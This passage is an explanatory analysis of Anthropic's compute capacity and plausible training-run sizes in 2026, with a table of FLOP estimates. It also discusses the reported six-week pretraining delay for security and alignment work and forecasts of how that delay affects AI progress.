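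This division would suit Anthropic's fleet, with Trainium2 generating attempts and Ironwood pods doing the pretraining. It also fits SemiAnalysis' explanation that Anthropic chose Trainium2 because it planned to rely heavily on reinforcement learning. But the division is inferred from what the chips are good at, and Amazon's statements would be equally true if Anthropic did all its pretraining on Trainium2.

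### A realistic range

The largest identified campus is a better basis than the whole fleet for estimating the size of a single training run in late 2026. If Anthropic used between a fifth and a half of the first 16 buildings at New Carlisle, at 30 to 40 per cent utilisation for 60 to 120 days, it could do about 2 × 10^26 to 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. Training in 8-bit numbers could up to double the top of that range. Without that increase, the same range would take 34,000 to 225,000 Ironwoods running at 35 per cent utilisation for 90 days. The roughly 75,000 Ironwoods at Lake Mariner would fall in the lower half of the range once they were all working.

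The hardware rows below assume 90 days at 35 per cent utilisation in BF16, with every chip in use.

| Run or cluster | FLOP | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Claude models of the year | Under 10^26 | 2026 | McCandlish |
| xAI's Grok-3 | More than 10^26 | February 2025 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | 3 × 10^26 | 2026 | Nesov's guess |
| 500,000 Trainium2 | 9.1 × 10^26 | October 2025 | Chips reported by Amazon |
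| Anthropic's next large model | 1.5 × 10^27 | Starts January 2027 | Nesov's guess |
| New Carlisle, 16 buildings | 1.8 × 10^27 | March 2026 | Epoch AI's site estimate |
| 1 million Ironwoods | 6.3 × 10^27 | – | Ceiling in the Google deal |

Epoch AI finds that the compute used in the largest language-model training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, though it has little data on closed models after early 2025. Starting from 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, that rate would give 1.3 to 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. Anthropic's hardware could just about support a run of that size at one site. Most of Anthropic's released models used less than a tenth of that compute, so either Anthropic did not intend them to match the trend or growth has slowed since early 2025.

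Nesov guesses that the next model will take 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP to train. A 90-day run of that size would need about 830,000 Trainium2 chips, most of New Carlisle, or 240,000 Ironwoods, about a quarter of the million that Google agreed to provide. Nesov had earlier expected 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic for a frontier model of 2027, but cut that figure after McCandlish's statement.

### The delay of November 2026

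Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next model in November 2026. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed this by at least six weeks, to January. It mainly wanted to strengthen the security around the model's parameters and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible worry about one, prompted the decision. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic would wait longer if it had to.

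In six weeks, half a million Trainium2 chips would do 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP at 35 per cent utilisation, several times what most of the 2026 models took. Anthropic can still use the chips for experiments, reinforcement learning or customers during the pretraining pause. Besides delaying pretraining, the company is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety work, as a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) points out.

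Anthropic could recover some of the lost time by adding hardware. In May, Epoch AI thought that outside forecasts implied roughly fourfold growth in Anthropic's computing power over 2026. At that rate, the fleet would grow 17 per cent in six weeks. A run that would have taken 90 days would then take 77 on the same share of the larger fleet, recovering 13 of the 42 days lost.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown, modelled how the six-week delay would affect AI progress as a whole. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. Research continues during the six weeks, and the group thinks research is what brings those capabilities closer. Another of Amodei's measures, a 14-day wait before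 Anthropic uses each new frontier model for research on improving later ones, has a larger effect in the same model. If Anthropic kept to that wait throughout AI's takeover of AI research, Lifland expects it would delay full automation of the research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is describing Anthropic's position against its competitors, so he can be right even if the forecast of two or three days is also right. The cluster in Indiana can now perform 10^26 FLOP in ten days, so the six-week wait for better security and alignment is several times longer than the computing for most of the year's models would have taken there.
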